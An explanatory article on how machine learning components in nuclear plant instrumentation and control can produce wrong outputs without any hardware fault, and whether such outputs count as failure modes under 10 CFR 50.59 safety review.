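# Anomalous AI outputs as a failure mode in nuclear control and monitoring systems

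## Nuclear control systems, machine learning and the safety review

The instrumentation and control systems of a nuclear power plant measure the state of the reactor and either act on the measurements or show them to operators. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer, is now a candidate for some of this work. A machine learning component can produce an anomalous output, meaning one that differs from what its intended function requires given the true state of the plant, whether or not anything in the component has broken. Engineers who want to install such a component must decide whether an anomalous output is a failure mode and whether the plant's existing safety analysis already covers it. In the United States, a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, makes coverage by the existing analysis one of the tests of whether a plant's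 owner may change the plant without asking the regulator first.

### Protection, control and monitoring

A power reactor boils water, directly or through a heat exchanger called a steam generator. The steam drives a turbine, condenses, and returns as feedwater.

Protection systems act when something has gone wrong. The reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure, water level and neutron flux with fixed limits. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system trips the reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still produces heat, at first roughly 6 percent of full power, because fission products are still decaying. Another protection system, the engineered safety features actuation system, therefore starts the pumps and opens the valves that keep the fuel cool. Designers commonly give each critical measurement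 four separate channels and let any two of them cause a trip, so a single faulty channel can neither block a trip nor cause one.

Control systems keep the plant at the conditions operators want during normal operation. A feedwater controller typically uses measurements of the water level in the steam generator, the steam flow leaving it and the feedwater flow entering it. If more steam leaves than water enters, or the level falls below its set value, the controller opens the feedwater valve further. Other controllers regulate reactor power and pressure. In a pressurised water reactor, the pressure controller uses electric heaters and a cold spray.

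Monitoring systems inform people. They include the indicators and alarms in the control room, the plant computer, and equipment that tracks vibration or wear. They do not move valves, so an error in one causes harm only if someone acts, or fails to act, because of it.

Control, monitoring and protection systems are not fully separate. If the feedwater flow signal jumps high, the controller closes the valve, the level in the steam generator falls, and the protection system trips the reactor on low level unless the level correction or an operator compensates in time. Monitoring data can also affect the protection system through calibration. The same flow signal usually enters a heat balance, which calculates the reactor's actual power, and technicians adjust the protection system's neutron flux channels to agree with that calculation.

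### What a machine learning component is, and where one could sit

In its simplest form the component is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, *ŷ = f(x; θ)*. Here *x* is the input (say, twenty sensor readings), *ŷ* is the output and *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers, or parameters. Developers collect *N* examples in which they know both the input *xᵢ* and the right answer *yᵢ*, and a training program searches for the parameters that make the average error small:

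*(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)*

*L* is the measure of error the developers have chosen. For a plant component, they would normally then freeze *θ*, so that the model, like any other software, gives the same output for the same input. But a reviewer can't compare the model with a written rule, as they could with a conventional program's code, because the model has a documented purpose and a set of examples, and nobody wrote down the rule that connects them.

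One use of machine learning is to estimate a sensor's reading from other measurements. For example, a model can calculate feedwater flow from pressures, temperatures and pump speeds, either to check the flow meter or to replace its reading. The effect of the estimate depends on whether it is shown on a screen, used in the heat balance, or sent straight to the feedwater controller.

A fault classifier converts many signals into a label, such as "pump bearing wear" or "normal". *Making AI fit for purpose* (Nuclear News, 2024) reported that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have worked on combining a diagnostic tool with generative AI that would explain the diagnosis to operators in real time. A camera with an image-recognition model can read the needle of an old dial gauge, so the plant does not have to wire in a new transmitter. The model outputs a number, which does not show whether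 the reading is correct.

A model's output has the most serious consequences when the model is the controller and its output is a command to a valve, a pump or a control rod. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA are preparing a demonstration of an AI-driven autonomous reactor called PROMETHEUS, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. Because this is a plan at a national laboratory, it is not evidence of what commercial plants do.

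The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, describes several decades of research on these applications. Classic examples include neural networks for on-line condition monitoring and learned methods for fault diagnosis and anomaly detection. The publication describes the move from research into the field as "not straightforward", and lists the industry's safety culture and the quality and quantity of plant data among the reasons.

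### What plants use now

Plants mostly use machine learning to find documents. According to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, IEEE Spectrum reported in early October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States had had the chance that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had done so. In that account, "operations" means searching databases, helping staff prepare government filings and looking up how earlier problems were solved.

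The largest of these launches was the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Its Californian developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced on 18 August that NIVA was available across the North American fleet to plants that belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). One of its assistants answers questions in plain language and cites the records behind its answers. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists regulatory guides, industry standards and EPRI technical reports among that assistant's sources. Another assistant searches operating experience, the industry's reports on past events, by meaning as well as by keyword. A troubleshooting module is in development, with a pilot due later in 2026.

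Atomic Canyon supplied its earlier tool, Neutron Enterprise, to Diablo Canyon in California, where staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records and procedures. In The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), an executive at the plant's owner described the tool as a "copilot" rather than a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there is "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right ...". In October 2026 he still expected people to remain involved in plant decisions for a very long time, as IT之家 relayed. He sells the product and so has a reason to reassure people, but his account fits what the product does.

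Sorting reports is similar to searching documents. Plant staff write a condition report for anything amiss, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced people spend tens of hours reviewing the reports. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes MIRACLE, an Idaho National Laboratory tool built to take over part of that review. If such a tool misfiles a report, somebody may learn of a leak late, but the error does not move a valve.

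Machine learning is also used beyond paperwork, to monitor the physical state of the reactor core. Blue Wave AI Labs' ThermalLimits.ai forecasts the thermal limits of boiling water reactors, which are the margins that keep fuel from overheating. Blue Wave, Constellation and Southern Nuclear shared an IAEA innovation award for it in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* cites the Energy Department as saying that Blue Wave's tools were deployed at two Constellation plants.

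Verdantix's *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI* credits AI at Constellation's Limerick station with flagging miscalibrated sensors before they forced power reductions, but this claim comes from a consultancy, not the plant. Verdantix projects savings of $80 million over three years across Constellation's fleet. Cipher News reports that Blue Wave estimates savings of up to $80 million a year if all 32 American boiling water reactors used its tool. Both figures are sales estimates, and neither shows how often the tools are wrong.

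Some vendors plan to bring their products closer to the control room. Nuclearn (2026), whose existing products deal mainly with documents, announced in August that it would use plant simulators from GSE Solutions to build operator decision support and tools that flag early signs of equipment drift. Regulators and developers have begun to prepare for such uses. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that built a use case around AI in real-time plant monitoring and worked through it on paper. So commercial plants have very little operating history with learned sensors and learned controllers, the components that matter most here.

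### Fault, failure and failure mode

Engineers use several words here that everyday English treats as synonyms. Take a pressure transmitter with a cracked seal.

The crack is a *fault*, a defect in hardware, software, data or design that can cause a failure. A fault can go unnoticed for years.

A *failure* is the event in which a transmitter stops performing its required function. The *failure mode* is how the failure appears at the boundary of the item under analysis, such as "output reads low" or "output frozen". Different faults can produce the same failure mode, and only the mode affects whatever receives the signal.

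*Redundancy* means providing more channels or pumps than a function needs, so that the function continues if one is lost. In a *common cause failure*, two or more channels fail from one shared cause, which defeats redundancy. The standard concern is identical software in all four channels of a protection system. For learned components, shared training data is a further concern.

### The review path under 10 CFR 50.59

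American nuclear plants change constantly, partly because manufacturers stop making old parts. 10 CFR 50.59 lets the holder of an operating licence make many of these changes without prior regulatory approval. The licensee judges each change against the plant's safety analysis report, the licensing document that describes the plant and the malfunctions and accidents already analysed. The licensee must keep this report up to date, so it is usually called the UFSAR, short for "updated final safety analysis report".

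The licensee conducts the review itself, in steps.

1. **Screening.** Engineers ask whether the change could adversely affect a design function, roughly a job that the safety analysis report relies on the equipment to do. If it could not, they record why and go ahead.
2. **Evaluation.** If it could, they put eight questions to the change. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety, or in the consequences of either? Could it create an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result from those already evaluated? Would it exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in fission products, or depart from a calculation method that the report describes?
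3. **Approval.** One "yes" among the eight is enough. The licensee must then apply for a licence amendment, and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), must grant it before the change takes effect. A change that requires new technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, needs an amendment in any case.

Everything in this path compares the plant after the change with the plant before it. This makes the rule very useful for deciding what "new" means, but it also means that reviews with no earlier analysis have to work differently.

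Licensees use NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) for software. It covers changes ranging from swapping one analogue meter for a microprocessor-based instrument to replacing a whole protection system. It counts computer programs, data and the presentation of data as digital modifications, so a learned estimator falls within its scope. The guidance highlights failure modes that the old equipment did not have, the merging of functions into fewer devices, and common cause failure in software. Its strictest advice is that engineers replacing either of the two protection systems should not rely on a qualitative assessment, which is a documented judgement that a software common cause failure is sufficiently unlikely.

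NEI wrote this guidance because the 2002 version had not worked well. According to NEI, the industry had not applied that version consistently or thoroughly, and the NRC doubted its effectiveness. These problems arose with digital equipment in general, well before the current interest in machine learning.

The NRC does not seem to think that learned components need a new rule. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist there, said that an agency review had found existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He added that showing explainability and interpretability, to the standard the regulations require, was a more nuanced matter, and that consensus standards were scarce. (Readers who go to the agency's website should know that, since an executive order of 29 September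 2026, pages such as NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) may say "super intelligence" where older ones say AI.)

The rule may change slightly. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a large package of licensing reforms, and its chairman hoped a final version would reach the commissioners around the end of the year or early in the next, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that the package would let licensees use quantitative risk results to show that a change does not cause a "more than minimal" increase. Licensees would still need numbers for the calculation, and these are hard to get for a learned component.

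### Wrong with nothing broken

Developers might train a feedwater flow estimator on two years of records, nearly all from steady operation at full power. If the plant later runs at 70 percent power with a pump out of service, a combination absent from those records, the estimate might be 4 percent low. A technician would find no fault, because the sensors are in calibration, the processor executes every instruction correctly, and the parameters are exactly those that the plant tested and accepted. The same readings would produce the same wrong estimate again.

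The fault may lie in the training data, or in the decision to specify a function by examples that left this state out. But an engineer who lists failure modes by asking how each part can break may never list this one, because every part worked as built. If the wrong estimate goes to the feedwater controller, the valve still opens too far.

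## How a machine learning component comes to produce an anomalous output

The feedwater flow estimator that read 4 percent low with a pump out of service had passed its tests. Developers train and test such a model on its average error, and two years of mostly steady operation include little data from unusual conditions, so errors in those conditions barely affect the average.

### How little an average guarantees

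Suppose a plant can be in states *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. State *k* makes up a share *pₖ* of the training records, and the model's average error in that state is *rₖ*. Training makes the overall average small:

*R = Σ pₖ rₖ*

No error is negative, so a known *R* limits the error in any one state only to

*rₖ ≤ R / pₖ*

The limit is weaker for rarer states. If a state is absent from the records, *pₖ* is zero and there is no limit.

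In two years of one-minute records from a hypothetical plant, a pump was out of service 0.1% of the time, about 17 hours in total. The two candidate estimators below each have a constant error in each state, to simplify the arithmetic.

| | Error at full power | Error with a pump out | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.20% | 4% | 0.204% |
| Estimator B | 0.19% | 8% | 0.198% |

A reviewer who knew only A's average error could rule out pump-out errors above 204 percent, but that limit is too high to be useful. B has the lower average error even though its error in the rare pump-out state is twice as large, so a developer who ranks models by average error would install B. Many developers minimise squared error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, and they would choose A here. But if the pump-out state made up less than about one minute in 12,000 (under an hour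 and a half in the two years), they would choose B as well.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes in general terms how statistical learning makes the same tradeoff, giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, so error rates rise when the rare cases become common. If a plant ran for a month with the pump out of service, estimator A's error for that month would be 4 percent, regardless of its acceptance test result.

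In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) built a fast learned substitute for MAAP, a code that simulates severe reactor accidents. They used 11,000 simulated 72-hour accidents at a Korean reactor design, each starting with a total loss of component cooling water, and held back 1,100 for testing. They trained the model by minimising mean squared error. They scored each test accident by *R²*, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast no better than a flat line at each variable's average. The median score was 0.938, but 3.2 percent of the accidents scored below zero.

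When Jeong and colleagues let a model trained with an earlier recipe look back over 30 time steps instead of 10, its median accuracy score rose from 0.899 to 0.929, but the share of accidents scoring below zero rose from 9.7 to 19.8 percent. Anyone choosing by median score would have picked the version with twice as many failures. These percentages don't apply to a flow estimator, because the model forecasts simulated accidents and doesn't read plant instruments. A flow estimator could probably show a similar gap between its typical and worst results, though, because any model trained on average error can.

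### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained network is a formula that returns a number for any input, however different from its training data. According to *Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023), if a new input *x′* lies within some small distance *ε* of a training input *x*, a well-trained model performs about as well as it did in training. Beyond that distance, the model is extrapolating, and its performance typically drops considerably.

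Training examples determine a neural network's function only where there are examples. Elsewhere, the function's shape depends on how the network is built (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023, *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*). Many common networks continue in a straight line far outside their training data. For example, a straight line may fit the relation between pump speed and feedwater flow very well near full power. At much lower speeds the real relation bends, so a network that continues the straight line produces estimates that move away from the true flow without any jump.

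*Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) reports the experiment with the clearest counts of how much damage this does in a nuclear application. It is a conference paper that preceded the journal article *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions*. The experiment simulated EBR-II, a sodium-cooled test reactor in Idaho with two main coolant pumps. In 1,024 simulated events, one pump slowed to between 51.6 and 100 percent of its normal speed. The researchers trained a network on a tenth of that data to calculate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which instruments generally can't reach, from the coolant temperature above the core and the total coolant flow. An answer within 10 °C counted as correct. The researchers then added 250 events in which the pump slowed much further, to between 0 and 38.7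 percent, a range absent from training.

Their counts work out to about 24 percent wrong answers in the familiar range and 27 percent in the unfamiliar one. Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network inaccurate to give a filter something to reject, so neither figure describes a well-made estimator, and the small rise is weak evidence about how steeply accuracy falls. The experiment is better evidence that an output can be right even when an out-of-distribution input removes the grounds for trusting it. Nearly three quarters of the answers in the unfamiliar range were still correct.

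Work on fusion machines provides similar evidence. *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025) tests models that label the state of a hot plasma. The researchers removed from the training data every plasma pulse that combined high pressure with a strongly shaped cross-section, then ran the models on such pulses. In the two pulses they present, the labels were mostly right, except during one stretch when the plasma was flickering between states. Two pulses are not many, but the pattern is plausible. Extrapolation errors can be confined to a small region with good performance all around it, and a few spot checks will easily miss them.

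Sometimes the unfamiliar input comes from normal operation. For *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), researchers collected data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, and set aside nine intentional start-ups and power increases in which the neutron signal changed by up to 5 percent per second. They chose these events because a conventional failure detection system might flag them, producing a false alarm.

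A forecasting model can also drift away from its training data when it runs on its own predictions. The accident model of Jeong and colleagues predicts one time step ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Of the step lengths tested, five minutes gave the lowest one-step error. But a 72-hour forecast needs more than 800 five-minute steps, and with the earlier training method the average error over the whole run was 38 to 46 times the one-step error. With hourly steps the ratio was only about 3 to 6. A supplier's figure for one-step accuracy therefore doesn't measure how accurate such a product will be in use.

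Narrow training data is common in this field. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, notes that most earlier applications fitted only specific, detailed scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that reactor physics models need to generalise better.

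### Sharp responses to small changes

An input can lie very close to the training data and still cause trouble if the learned function is steep there. For a small change *δᵢ* in each input, the output changes by roughly

*Δŷ ≈ Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) δᵢ*

Suppose an estimator has twenty inputs, and a 1 percent change in any one of them moves the output by 0.5 percent. Each sensor can be off by 0.2 percent and still be within calibration. If every sensor is off by that much and the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.45 percent. If all the errors push the output in the same direction, it moves by 2 percent. Tests with random noise will almost never produce that combination, but a shared cause might, such as a warm instrument cabinet that shifts many channels together.

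Attackers deliberately search for this combination. According to the National Academies, researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 percent on a standard image-recognition benchmark. The direction in which the output changes steeply exists whether or not anyone attacks the plant, though accidental input changes are much less likely to fall along it.

Whether a disturbance changes a classifier's output depends on its type as well as its size. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) covers neural networks that classify anomalies in time series from the space sector. A classifier is locally robust if no disturbance of a given kind and size changes its label. Below a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, which corresponds to a disturbance with about 1.8 percent of the signal's amplitude, the classifier was never locally robust, except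 to simple rescaling. For rescaling, the boundary was 20 decibels, or about 10 percent. Among the random disturbances, uniform noise did the least harm and Poisson noise the most. Poisson noise arises from counting separate random events, as many neutron detectors do. Testing with a more convenient type of noise could therefore overstate the robustness of a model that reads neutron signals.

### Signals added or removed by reconstruction

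Operators may want a model to remove noise from a signal or to estimate the power distribution across a whole core from a limited number of detectors. The training objective for these tasks can create artefacts, meaning structure in the output that comes from the model rather than the plant.

A model that minimises squared error aims at the average of all the true signals that could lie behind a given input:

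*f\*(x) = E[y | x]*

If a set of readings fits a flow of 60 percent and a flow of 100 percent equally well, the best answer by this measure is 80 percent, even if the plant never runs at 80 percent. The same averaging pulls a reconstruction towards whatever was typical in training. A control rod that accidentally drops into the core causes a local dip in the power distribution, and a model trained only on healthy cores may leave that dip out of its reconstruction. A model can also turn a chance pattern in the noise into a neat peak, because such patterns usually came with a peak in the training data.

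This problem appeared earlier in medical imaging. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) tested six networks that reconstruct medical scans from incomplete measurements. Tiny, deliberately chosen disturbances in the input produced severe artefacts in some of the reconstructed images. Some networks blurred or lost small details, and some produced worse images when given more measurements.

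*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, a later paper by Genzel, Macdonald and März, compared networks with a classical reconstruction method and found the networks about as resistant to worst-case disturbances. Adding noise to the training inputs was important to that resistance. The 2020 results therefore apply to particular networks and training methods, not to learned reconstruction in general. They are still a good reason to ask a supplier which disturbances it tested.

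### Misleading correlations and drifting plants

A model uses any feature of its training data that predicts the right answer, whether or not the two are physically related. The National Academies give the example of a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

A feedwater flow estimator could learn to rely on electrical output. In steady operation, feedwater flow, steam flow and electrical output rise and fall together, so electrical output predicts feedwater flow very well. But plants can also send steam past the turbine, straight to the condenser. Electrical output then falls while the steam generators still need feedwater, and the estimator would report a drop in flow that never happened. Testing on held-out records from steady operation would not expose this weakness, because the correlation holds in those records too.

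A correlation that held in the training data can stop holding when the plant changes. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) proposes using a machine learning model's estimates in place of readings from in-core neutron detectors that have failed or been bypassed. It reports that the predictions were reliable, using data from four fuel cycles, but warns that a new fuel design or a different way of controlling reactivity could change the data substantially. Plants make such changes deliberately, and the people planning them may not consider the effect on the estimator.

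When a sensor drifts, a learned component that uses its readings passes the drift on in a form that may be hard to recognise. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated reactor in a steady state, in which one coolant temperature sensor drifts and a learned component uses its readings to estimate fuel temperature. An engineer who saw such an estimate move might look for the cause in the core rather than the sensor.

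A sensor error can also get into the model during training. Deposits in a feedwater flow meter can make it read high. If developers use that meter's readings as the target values, the model will learn to predict the true flow plus the error caused by the deposits. Once maintenance staff clean the meter, it reads correctly again, but the model's estimate is still too high.

### Confident answers without grounds

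Many classifiers report a probability with their label, and a reader may take it for the chance that the label is correct. In a typical network it is a rescaled score. The network calculates a score *zᵢ* for each label it knows and converts the scores with

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)*

The probabilities add up to 1 across the known labels, so the network must divide the probability for an unknown type of fault among those labels. Suppose a pump monitor gives "bearing wear" a score of 6 and "normal" a score of 1. The reported probability of bearing wear is 99.3 percent. If a more extreme input, well outside the training data, doubles both scores, the probability rises to 99.995 percent, even though the training data provide less evidence for that prediction. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that image classifiers can confidently give known labels to unrecognisable pictures.

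Estimators of continuous quantities have a similar weakness. Developers can train a network to give an error band as well as a value, but Wang and colleagues explain that the band captures only the noise in the training data, not the uncertainty that comes from having no relevant data. The flow estimator could attach a band of 0.3 percent to a value that is 4 percent low.

One way to get at the missing part is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure their disagreement. With *M* networks and predictions *μₘ*, the measure is

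*σ² = (1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²*

where *μ̄* is their average. This works when the networks go different ways in unfamiliar territory. They need not. If the true flow is 100 and five networks give 95.9, 96.0, 96.0, 96.0 and 96.1, then *σ* is about 0.06 while the error is 4. All five had the same gap in their data.

Such groups of networks were overconfident in some regions in *Toward Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty in networks that model turbulence. It also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation and runs one network many times with different neurons switched off at random, and found it underconfident. Wang and colleagues, relying on earlier work, warn that Monte Carlo dropout can instead considerably underestimate uncertainty. Because the direction of the error depends on the problem, a standard correction factor can't fix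 it.

### What retraining changes

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data produces a different function. Jeong and colleagues trained their final model four times, changing only the random seed. The four versions failed, with scores below zero, on 35, 53, 30 and 51 of the 1,100 test accidents. The version with 35 failures had the lowest median score, so a ranking by median would have put it last, behind two versions with more than 50 failures each.

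The training recipe had a larger effect. Failures fell from 9.7 percent with the earlier recipe to 3.2 percent with the final one, while the one-step error hardly changed. A plant that relied on the one-step error as its acceptance test would not have detected this improvement, or a rise in failures of the same size.

A plant might retrain its flow estimator after every refuelling to match the new core. The average error could stay at 0.2 percent each time while the weak spot moved from one pump arrangement to another. Any list of known weak spots therefore applies only to one set of trained parameters.

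### Invented text

Generative language models have the same problem. Developers train them to give high probability, again on average, to the next word in a very large body of text. That objective rewards text that reads like a correct answer, and an invented value can read exactly like a correct one.

Argonne has worked on combining a diagnostic tool with a generative model that explains its results. In such a system, the diagnostic tool might correctly identify a faulty flow meter, but the explanation might include rising vibration on a pump that no sensor had recorded, because explanations of pump trouble often include it. An assistant that searches documents could likewise supply a torque value for a bolt that the manual does not cover. Citations help if the reader opens the cited record and checks that the value is there.

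### Comparison with an analogue transmitter

Plant operators have decades of experience with faulty instruments. A common type of analogue transmitter represents its measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A broken wire gives zero current, which no real pressure or level can produce. Other faults drive the signal to the top of its range, freeze it, or make it noisy. A machine learning component can produce all of these outputs, but for different reasons.

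| Output as the controller or operator sees it | Typical cause in an analogue transmitter | Possible cause in a learned component with healthy hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Off scale, high or low | Broken wire, lost power, failed electronics | Extreme extrapolation, unless the software clips the output to the normal range |
| Frozen | Blocked sensing line, stuck electronics | A region where the learned function is flat |
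| Noisy | Loose connection, electrical interference | A region where the learned function is steep |
| Slow drift | Ageing, loss of calibration | Drift in an input, or a plant that has changed since training |
| Smooth, in range and wrong in certain plant states | Physical conditions outside the calibration | Extrapolation, a misleading correlation or a reconstruction artefact |

In the first four rows, whatever receives the signal can't tell the two kinds of instrument apart. They differ most in the last row, although analogue instruments can fail this way too. For example, heat in the containment building can change the density of the water in a level instrument's sensing line and produce a plausible but false reading. Engineers can calculate that error in advance from the physics and allow for it. They have no comparable formula for predicting in which plant states a learned estimate will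 be 4 percent low. A technician who tests the component after the plant returns to full power will find that it works.

The learned estimate also tends to agree with other plant signals because it is calculated from them. An analogue flow meter that fails low usually contradicts the pump speeds and pressures around it, but a wrong flow value calculated from those same speeds and pressures may look entirely consistent with them.

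A familiar failure at the input can also produce a different failure at the output. Jeong and colleagues ran their earlier model with its ten on/off signals frozen at their initial values. These signals record such things as whether a pump is running, and a data link that held its last value could freeze them in a plant. The median score fell from 0.899 to −4.68. The output did not freeze, because the model still calculated new pressures, temperatures and levels at every step.

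Even a good forecast can contain smooth but wrong values. Jeong and colleagues chose one accident to show their final model's typical performance. The forecast for it scored 0.939, almost exactly the median, and follows the sharp temperature peaks between 15 and 20 hours. After about 40 hours, however, the predicted steam generator water level drifts below the level in the reference simulation. Without that simulation, an operator would have had little reason to doubt the prediction.

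## When an anomalous output counts as a failure mode

Engineers can call an output wrong because it violates the component's written specification, differs from the true state of the plant, or doesn't do the job the plant needs done. Often all three are true. When only one or two are, whether the output counts as a failure depends on which standard the engineers use.

### Three standards for a wrong output

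Suppose a plant buys a learned feedwater flow estimator for a control room display. The specification requires every estimate to be within 2 percent of the true flow. Later the plant also feeds the estimate into the heat balance, which calculates reactor power.

Calculated power is roughly proportional to feedwater flow. If the flow estimate is 1 percent low, operators who hold the calculated power at 100 percent are running the reactor at about 101 percent. The plant's engineers have worked out that the reactor stays within its power limit as long as the estimate is no more than 0.5 percent low. An estimate that is too high only makes the plant produce less electricity than it could.

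| Estimate compared with true flow | Meets the specification? | Keeps the reactor within its power limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% high | Yes | Yes |
| 1% low | Yes | No |
| 3% high | No | Yes |
| 3% low | No | No |

All four estimates differ from the true flow, and together they cover every combination of answers to the other two questions. An estimate can also match the true flow but break the specification, for example if the specification requires a blank display whenever an input is missing and the estimator shows a value anyway.

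Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) make a similar distinction in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. Their diagram compares the size of an output's error with an accuracy bound, a requirement and a safety threshold. One output in the diagram is accurate but still unsafe, because the safety threshold is stricter than the accuracy bound. They call an output "failed" only if it breaks the requirement. By that definition, the estimate that is 1 percent low has not failed, even though it takes the reactor over its power limit.

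### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary of dependable computing leads to a different answer. It comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They place a third term, error, between fault and failure: a fault causes an error, which is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. ("Error" here means a wrong internal state, not the numerical difference between an estimate and the truth.)

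For the estimator that had no training data with a pump out of service, the chain runs as follows.

1. The gap in the training data leaves a fault in the learned function. The fault is dormant while every pump runs.
2. A pump goes out of service, and the new combination of readings activates the fault.
3. The estimator calculates a flow that is 4 percent low. While that value is only in the estimator's memory, it is an error.
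4. The estimator sends the value to the feedwater controller, and the error becomes a failure.

An error doesn't always reach step 4. The software might overwrite the value before anything uses it, or compare it with another measurement and reject it. If the failure does occur, it acts as a fault on the controller, and the chain starts again one level up.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function and explicitly reject using the written description of that function instead. An output can therefore meet its specification and still be a failure, in which case the fault is in the specification. By this definition, the estimate that is 1 percent low is a failure. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) defines a failed product as one that either can no longer perform a required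 function or can't stay within limits specified beforehand.

A nuclear reviewer has good reason to judge by function, because the reactor responds to the actual flow and power, whatever the supplier promised. But people can disagree about what the function is. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people sometimes recognise one only from its consequences. A plant can reduce these disputes by writing down, before anyone sees the test results, what each user needs from the output, how accurate it must be, and in which plant states they need it.

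### Functional insufficiency

Some engineers would object to calling the gap in the training data a fault, because the records were accurate and the code contains no mistake. Carmakers have the same difficulty with a camera system that works as built but does not recognise a pedestrian.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that come from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what the designers specified or in what the equipment can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of both. An automated driving function has an insufficiency of specification if its specification is incomplete about following distance, so that the car may drive too close to the one in front. It has a performance insufficiency if the range of its front radar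 is too short.

An insufficiency leads to errors only under what the standard calls triggering conditions. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which models errors and failures in AI components for driving, a combination of conditions activates the insufficiency, the component gives an erroneous output, and the output contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives glare as a typical triggering condition and a missed object or a "ghost" object as a typical erroneous output.

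For the flow estimator, the triggering condition is the pump going out of service. If the specification never mentioned that state, the insufficiency is in the specification, which the plant should amend. If the specification required 0.5 percent accuracy with a pump out and the trained model can't achieve it, the insufficiency is in performance, and the developers need more data or a different model.

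This sequence is much like the chain from fault to failure, and Avižienis and colleagues would probably class both insufficiencies as development faults. The choice of word still affects what a reviewer finds. An engineer looking for triggering conditions considers how the component would behave in each plant state, such as different pump arrangements, steam sent past the turbine, or a new fuel design. That search is much more likely to find the pump-out error than a search for parts that could break.

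ISO 21448 has no legal force in a nuclear plant, and its wording may change because ISO moved it into revision in October 2025. Its definitions also apply only to limits that contribute to a hazard, and many anomalous outputs do no harm or have done none yet.

### Hard cases

Suppose a network reconstructs the power distribution across a reactor core and adds a small false peak. The peak raises one region's estimated power from 79 to 82 percent of its thermal limit. Operators take no action until a region reaches 95 percent, so the artefact does not affect their decisions.

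The map shows a small peak that does not exist in the plant, but it still serves its purpose of warning operators when a region approaches its limit, so this output is not a failure. The reviewer should nevertheless list false peaks as a failure mode, because the same network might later add one that reaches 95 percent, and operators would then reduce power unnecessarily. The harmless example is evidence that the network can produce false peaks. It is also harmless only in the map's present use. If the plant later lets software adjust control rods from the map, the software could act on a small false peak that an operator would have ignored.

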